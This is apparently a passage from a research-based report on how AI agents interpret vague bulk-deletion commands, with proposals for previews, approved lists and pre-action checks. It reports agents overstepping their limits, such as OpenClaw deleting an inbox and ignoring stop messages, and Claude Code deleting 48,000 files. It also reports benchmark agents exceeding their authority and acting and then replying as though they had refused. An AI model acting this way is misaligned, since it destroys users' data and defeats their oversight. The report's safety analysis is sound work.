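The user needs a preview on a screen, not just a spoken one, when they have to judge messages individually, for instance because some contain contracts. The agent should also prefer a screen if deletion is permanent, two folder names sound alike, or the agent can't describe the set in one short rule. If the user is driving, the agent can save the list and send it to their phone for later.

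A screen can also show several interpretations of a command at once. In *Robust Voice Querying with MUVE*, Wei, Trummer and Anderson (2021) present a system for spoken database queries that does this. MUVE assigns a probability to each of several queries that sound like what the user said, runs a selection of them, and fills the screen with charts of the results. The user finds the right chart without repeating the question.

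For the Henderson command, such a screen could show the Henderson and Anderson folders side by side, each with its message count and a few subject lines. A user who had said "Anderson" would recognise the right client at a glance and could tap that panel to correct the name without speaking again. The agent could add panels for B and C, which sound the same as A but cover different messages.

### Approving by habit

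A preview doesn't help if the user agrees without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

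These percentages don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests were probably for harmless commands. An experiment in the second article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and had them work on code in a test environment. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

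Testers also did worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have taken less care than they would have with their own files, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

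Other research suggests that people get used to warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, but it fell more slowly when the warning's appearance changed.

If users catch so few mistakes, confirmation helps much less than it would if they were attentive. In the earlier example, the chance of a misheard name accounted for 90.5 of the expected loss from permanently erasing A. A confirmation that caught only 13.6% of misheard names would lower that to about 78. The percentage comes from coding commands, so it is only a rough guide to mail, but it is a reason for agents not to treat a routine "yes" as proof that they understood the command.

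An agent that requests permission for each of 180 deletions trains the user to say yes. It should ask for approval once, with a preview of all the deletions, so that the user has only one decision to think about. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to perform single actions. They may have read the plans more carefully, or the plans may have needed more correction.

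The agent can start its confirmation request with whatever is unusual. "Three of these are signed contracts" is harder to approve by reflex than a sentence that begins the same way every time. Before a permanent deletion, it could ask for a particular reply, such as "erase 180", instead of "yes". Someone who wasn't listening won't know the number, and another person in the room is unlikely to say it by chance. If the agent did this for every command, people would find it irritating and eventually get used to it.

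### Approving a fixed list

Even if a user reads the preview carefully, the agent may delete messages that weren't in it. Suppose the agent shows its preview at nine o'clock and the user agrees at noon. In the meantime, a colleague with access to the mailbox has moved 15 old messages into the Henderson folder. If the agent runs the same search again, it will delete 195 messages, including 15 the user had no chance to see.

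The user's approval should apply to a saved list of messages, not to the rule that produced it. When the agent acts, it can skip any message that the user has since moved or starred, and tell the user it did so. If new messages match the rule, the agent should show the user another preview before acting on them.

The list also has to identify individual messages rather than conversations, because deleting a conversation would also delete any reply that arrived after the user saw the list. For files, the list should record which version the user saw, because someone can change a file's contents without changing its name.

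A fixed list also prevents the agent from stretching an approval to cover something else, because approving 180 listed messages leaves much less to interpret than approving a vague request. Anthropic's automatic check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

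Developers can enforce confirmation outside the language model. One tool would list the emails to be deleted and give the list a number. The mail program would then show the list to the user and record their answer. A separate deletion tool would accept only the number of an approved list, so the agent could not delete anything else, even if it misinterpreted what the user said.

### An instruction that disappeared

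In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026). Yue's real inbox was much larger, and it triggered compaction, in which a program shortens the text an agent is working from to fit the model's limit. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

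Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail, with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Fortune reports that she lost her entire inbox, although one command in the screenshot was limited to mail from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

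Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply in which she said she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

Either way, only a sentence in the agent's context protected her mail. A deletion tool that required an approved list would have refused the commands, because she had never approved one. The test inbox gave false reassurance because, with bulk commands in general, a small set of items may never trigger the failure that a large one does. A developer should test the agent on a copy of a mailbox as large as the user's own.

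Yue's messages also went to the agent that had stopped following her instructions. A stop button needs to work without relying on the agent, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox.

### Files that the task did not name

In September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026). The developer described the incident in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives a detailed account in Ukrainian.

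The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair the copies and test them, without changing the originals. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. These junctions pointed to the developer's working files.

When the agent cleared out the old test environment, it followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. It deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were supposed to be deleted. The other 48,218 were working files. It also destroyed most of the data in the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents.

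According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent deleted 55,550 files with a cleanup script it had written itself. A preview that named only the test folder would have looked correct, because that was the folder the developer wanted the agent to clear. A file count could also have been misleading. If the counting program had ignored the junctions (links to other folders) and the deletion script had followed them, the preview would have shown only about 7,300 of the files to be deleted.

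To prevent this, the agent needs to find the real location of every file before it makes the list, and the deletion tool has to reject any file outside the approved folder. The tool should then delete only the files on the list, without searching the folders again. Making the originals read-only would have protected them even if these safeguards had failed.

Gmail poses a similar problem because its apparent folders are labels, and a message can have more than one. If 12 of the 180 Henderson messages are also labeled "Taxes", moving them to the trash removes them from both labels. The user asked only about Henderson, so the preview should mention those 12 messages.

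## What developers tell agents to do and how agents behave

A deletion tool that accepts only an approved list protects the mailbox however the language model responds to a vague command. Many agents have no such tool, so the result depends on the model's response. Some developers publish rules for how their models should handle such commands, and researchers have tested what agents do.

### OpenAI's rules for its models

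OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that, in general, an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also tells the model to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

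OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, much like a consultant under contract. It should also minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and cause as little disruption as it can.

The table shows one way to apply these rules to the Henderson command.

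| Rule | What the agent might do |
|---|---|
| Fill in missing details | Choose a cut-off for "old" without asking |
| Notice which actions depend on assumptions | Treat the 460 messages outside the folder as uncertain |
| Prefer reversible actions | Use the trash |
| Disclose what it did | Tell the user the cut-off, the folder and what it left |

An agent that followed all four rules would move the 180 messages of reading A to the trash and report what it did. The rules therefore favour acting and stating the assumption over asking a question when the user can easily undo the action. If the user asked for permanent deletion, or the name might be wrong, asking would fit the rules better.

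However, "as appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the model. The preference for little disruption doesn't settle that decision because, like PIQUE's ranking, it can't show which interpretation the user intended.

The Model Spec also ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. If the maker of a mail program tells the agent to ask before every permanent bulk deletion, the agent should still ask when an impatient user tells it not to.

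In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should treat false premises, such as a request to delete "both" backups when there are five.

These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests that measure how well models follow it.

### Making the same command vaguer

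UnderspecBench, the test in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, covers 69 routine jobs involved in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. Each job is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the way a real tool behaves. For each job, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and substituted phrases in it to produce 31 variants.

The variants differ in how clearly they express the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each job and 2,208 instructions in total. The files, the tools and the correct action are the same in all 32 versions, so any change in the agent's behaviour must come from the wording.

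A program then compares the system before and after each run. An agent succeeds only if it does the intended thing and nothing more. It oversteps if it changes the wrong object, for example by deleting the Anderson folder in a mailbox, or if it uses a broader operation than the job needs, such as deleting whole conversations to remove a few old messages.

The researchers tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it. When the agents acted, they overstepped 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. They often did nothing, so they overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as if it covered every run.

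The next table combines all five. The last three columns include only runs in which the agent acted, and one action can count as both kinds of mistake.

| Instruction | Agent acted | Right, nothing more | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest target | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Clearest intent | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
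| Vaguest intent | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Less potential damage | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| More potential damage | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The fall to 8.6% partly results from the test's design, because nobody could reliably pick the right object when "the old one" fits several. The 59.5% is more worrying, because it means the agents usually guessed when they could have stopped.

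DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83.0% of runs and asked a question in only 1.7%. It had the most fully correct runs (36.8%) but also the most oversteps (46.3%). A test that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first despite its oversteps.

How often agents acted too broadly also depended on what they were changing. Agents used too broad an action in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the job was to change one bounded object, such as a file or a project task. For jobs that went through shared controls, such as those that direct traffic or set storage limits, the rates were 59.8% and 77.2%.

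Mail programs have shared controls too. An agent could remove old Henderson mail by shortening how long the whole mailbox keeps messages, but this would also delete old mail from every other project. An agent that handles bulk commands probably shouldn't have access to such settings.

### Why danger alone prompts no question

Agents in UnderspecBench asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the intent became vaguer or the potential damage increased. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, and 49.6% at the vaguest. Its rate rose only from 42.0% to 47.1% as the potential damage increased.

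*Coding Agents Are Guessing* explains that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask. If it finds three old backups, it can list them and ask which one the user means. When the user's intention is very vague, the agent has no such list to offer. A command can also be dangerous without missing any information. An agent told to permanently erase a named folder, for example, has every value its tool call needs.

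This is a problem for the Henderson command because its target looks complete. The mailbox has exactly one folder called Henderson, so an agent that doesn't consider the other readings finds nothing missing to ask about. If there were two Henderson folders, the agent would be more likely to ask, even though the user might then lose fewer messages. Developers can't rely on agents to ask just because an operation is dangerous, which is another reason to enforce confirmation in the software.

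The software around a model also affects whether it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after analysing the problem or describing what it would do. The researchers suspect that it asked more in Codex because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this by adding one to OpenCode. The model matters too, since Haiku asked often in both programs it ran in.

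Someone who gives a spoken command may not notice whether the agent has finished or has stopped without asking. It therefore makes sense to give agents a clear "ask the user" tool, even if its exact effect is uncertain.

UnderspecBench is a limited guide to how mail agents behave. Its commands are typed, and its agents ran with the confirmation steps that many real products have switched off. The models tested are small or no longer current. The test accepts only one action as correct for each job, so it may count a reasonable alternative as an overstep.

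### Recognising when not to act

If a test only counts how often agents overstep, an agent that never does anything scores well. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing tasks in pairs. In one version, the agent has all it needs and should act. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the data means that it should refuse or ask. The agent scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that acts at random can't score above 25%.

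The test has 263 pairs covering eight reasons not to act. Two of these reasons are close to the problems of a bulk command: the request lacks a necessary detail, or it fits more than one action. These are the scores of four of the 17 models.

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | All eight reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
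| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 47.8% |

Gemini and Claude had the best overall scores of the 17 models, and GLM-5 had the best score for ambiguous actions. Each reason for holding back has only 30 to 39 pairs of tasks, so a few tasks can change a model's rank. It is clearer that models in general are worse at holding back than at acting. On average, they correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but only 59.1% of those they should have held back from.

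The models were no more careful when an action would change something. In tasks where they should have refused or asked, they did so in 63.0% of those that involved a change and 62.0% of those that involved only giving information. This result agrees with the UnderspecBench result on potential damage and comes from different tasks and many more models.

Some agents acted first and raised the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then replied as though it had refused. A mail agent that did this might delete 640 messages and then say, "I'm not sure which emails you mean," and the user would assume that nothing had been deleted.

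Liu and colleagues compared successive versions within four model families and found that newer models were not always better at holding back. Claude and Gemini had improved mainly by getting better at holding back, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

Under this scoring, an agent fails an ambiguous request if it carries out one of the task's key changes, even if it adds a warning. An agent that moved the 180 core Henderson messages to the trash and reported the rest would probably fail too, although the user may want exactly that.

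### What happens when an agent can ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps agents to have their questions answered. GPT-4o shortened 500 reports of software problems, removing much of the detail. Agents then tried to fix the problems from the full report, from the short one, or from the short one with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

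The models rarely asked questions unless the prompt told them to, so the researchers made asking compulsory in the third condition. Claude Sonnet 4 then did 89% as well as it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B did 54% as well. Across the models, asking raised success by up to 74% over the short report alone. These gains show that the answers helped, but they don't show that the agents knew when to ask, because asking was compulsory. In a separate test, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89% accuracy) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were good at telling short reports from full ones.

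An agent may also ask a question and then not use the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched for the files anyway. It solved 52.4% of problems when it had obtained the locations and 55.4% when it hadn't. All these models are now old, but a mail agent could make the same mistake if it heard "just the ones in the folder" and still ran the search it had already planned. Software can guard against this by putting the user's choice directly into the tool call.

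Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Bench*, found that asking questions can also make results worse. They took tasks that models could solve and added a fault to each request, such as an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing value or ambiguous wording. When the agents couldn't ask questions, average success fell by 41% to 50% on operating-system and database tasks, depending on the fault, and by 13% to 34% on tasks that used online services. Some of this loss was unavoidable because the faulty requests no longer contained all the information.

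Allowing agents to ask questions raised success on the operating-system and database tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, went from 48.7% to 66.0% when the wording was ambiguous. Allowing questions lowered success on the online-service tasks, by about 25 percentage points when the wording was ambiguous. After switching to conversation, some agents wrote tool calls in the wrong format. Others mistook a technical error for an unclear request and gave up.

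Bao and colleagues think the difference arises because an agent can inspect a file system or database and connect the user's answer to what it finds there, which it can't do with a closed service. A mail agent is somewhere in between, because it works through an online service but can search the mailbox.

Many agents used a risky tool before clarifying the request. In tasks where such a tool was available, agents avoided doing this nearly 60% of the time when the user's goal was unclear, but only about 29% of the time when a value was missing or the request assumed something false. Bao and colleagues also report that agents proceed with risky actions in 70% of cases, but that figure covers only requests with missing values or false assumptions.

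Agents also succeeded less often with simulated users who avoided giving details (about 57% of the time) than with hurried, impulsive ones (about 70%). Someone giving commands from a car may behave either way. An agent can act on a quick answer like "just the folder", but "whatever you think" doesn't clarify the command.

### Doing more than the user allowed

An agent can understand a command and still exceed it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of a user who asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete. The agent lists them, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. OpenClaw did something similar to Summer Yue's inbox, but the agent in this example deletes only promotions, and nobody loses anything important. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure because the user asked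 only for suggestions.

The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this kind. Each task contains something that might lead the agent to go too far. The instruction may not make clear how much it covers, or it may contain a phrase with two workable meanings. In some tasks, a large collection of items causes the agent to lose track of a limit it read earlier, which is also a risk in bulk commands. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

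Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (GLM 5.3). More reasoning barely changed the overall rate (19.1% against 19.3%). Agents also took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. This goes further than their evidence, because they designed the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and ordinary requests would presumably cause less trouble. But they checked only for particular actions listed in advance, so they missed any other kind of overreach.

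Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the program, the level of effort and the subject of the task. However, agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit of their authority is easier to see, so asking may not be what prevents the overreach.

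The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It answered whenever the agent contacted it and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised proposal, but few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. Asking real people might therefore prevent fewer mistakes. Even with the simulated user, the agent went too far in about one run in seven.

Agents seem much more likely to stay within the limits of a task when the prompt states them. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. It did something it wasn't asked to do in 17.1% of the runs without the statement, and in none of the runs with it. Qu and colleagues see this mainly as a problem for testing, because an agent that can read its limits in the prompt doesn't have to infer them.

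A mail program could use the same effect. Once the user has chosen an interpretation of the command, the software can add a sentence such as "Change only the 180 listed messages and nothing else." People rarely say such things aloud, so without the added sentence, a spoken command is more like the version that caused trouble.

*SNARE* (2026) found a similar rate of unauthorised extra actions, 19.51%, in harmless coding tasks. Its scenarios were also designed to bring out this behaviour, so the agreement with the 19.2% is little evidence of how often agents do this in everyday use. When asked to move a database to a new format, all four agents exposed passwords or keys for the live system.

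All of these agents received typed instructions, so they started with the right words, and none of the tests combined speech with bulk changes. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, already have successors, but some evidence suggests that the underlying problem has continued. In the SpecBridge test, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still often gave only one meaning of an open request.

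### Checking each action before it runs

A separate program can check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. One such program, ProvenanceGuard, tries to trace each part of a proposed call back to the user's request, the tool descriptions or earlier results. It first checks that the tool suits the request, and then that every value in the call has a source. Finally, it checks whether the context supports any other interpretation.

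Compared with simply having a language model judge each call, ProvenanceGuard reduced the error rate for calls that didn't match the user's intent from 44.3% to 2.1% on one set of tasks and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another, WorkBench. It also interrupted fewer of the WorkBench tasks that were going well (13.0% instead of 31.2%).

For the Henderson command, the last check should stop an agent from deleting the 640 messages of C, because A and B also fit the request. It would help less with a misheard name, because the guard can trace "Henderson" to the transcript.
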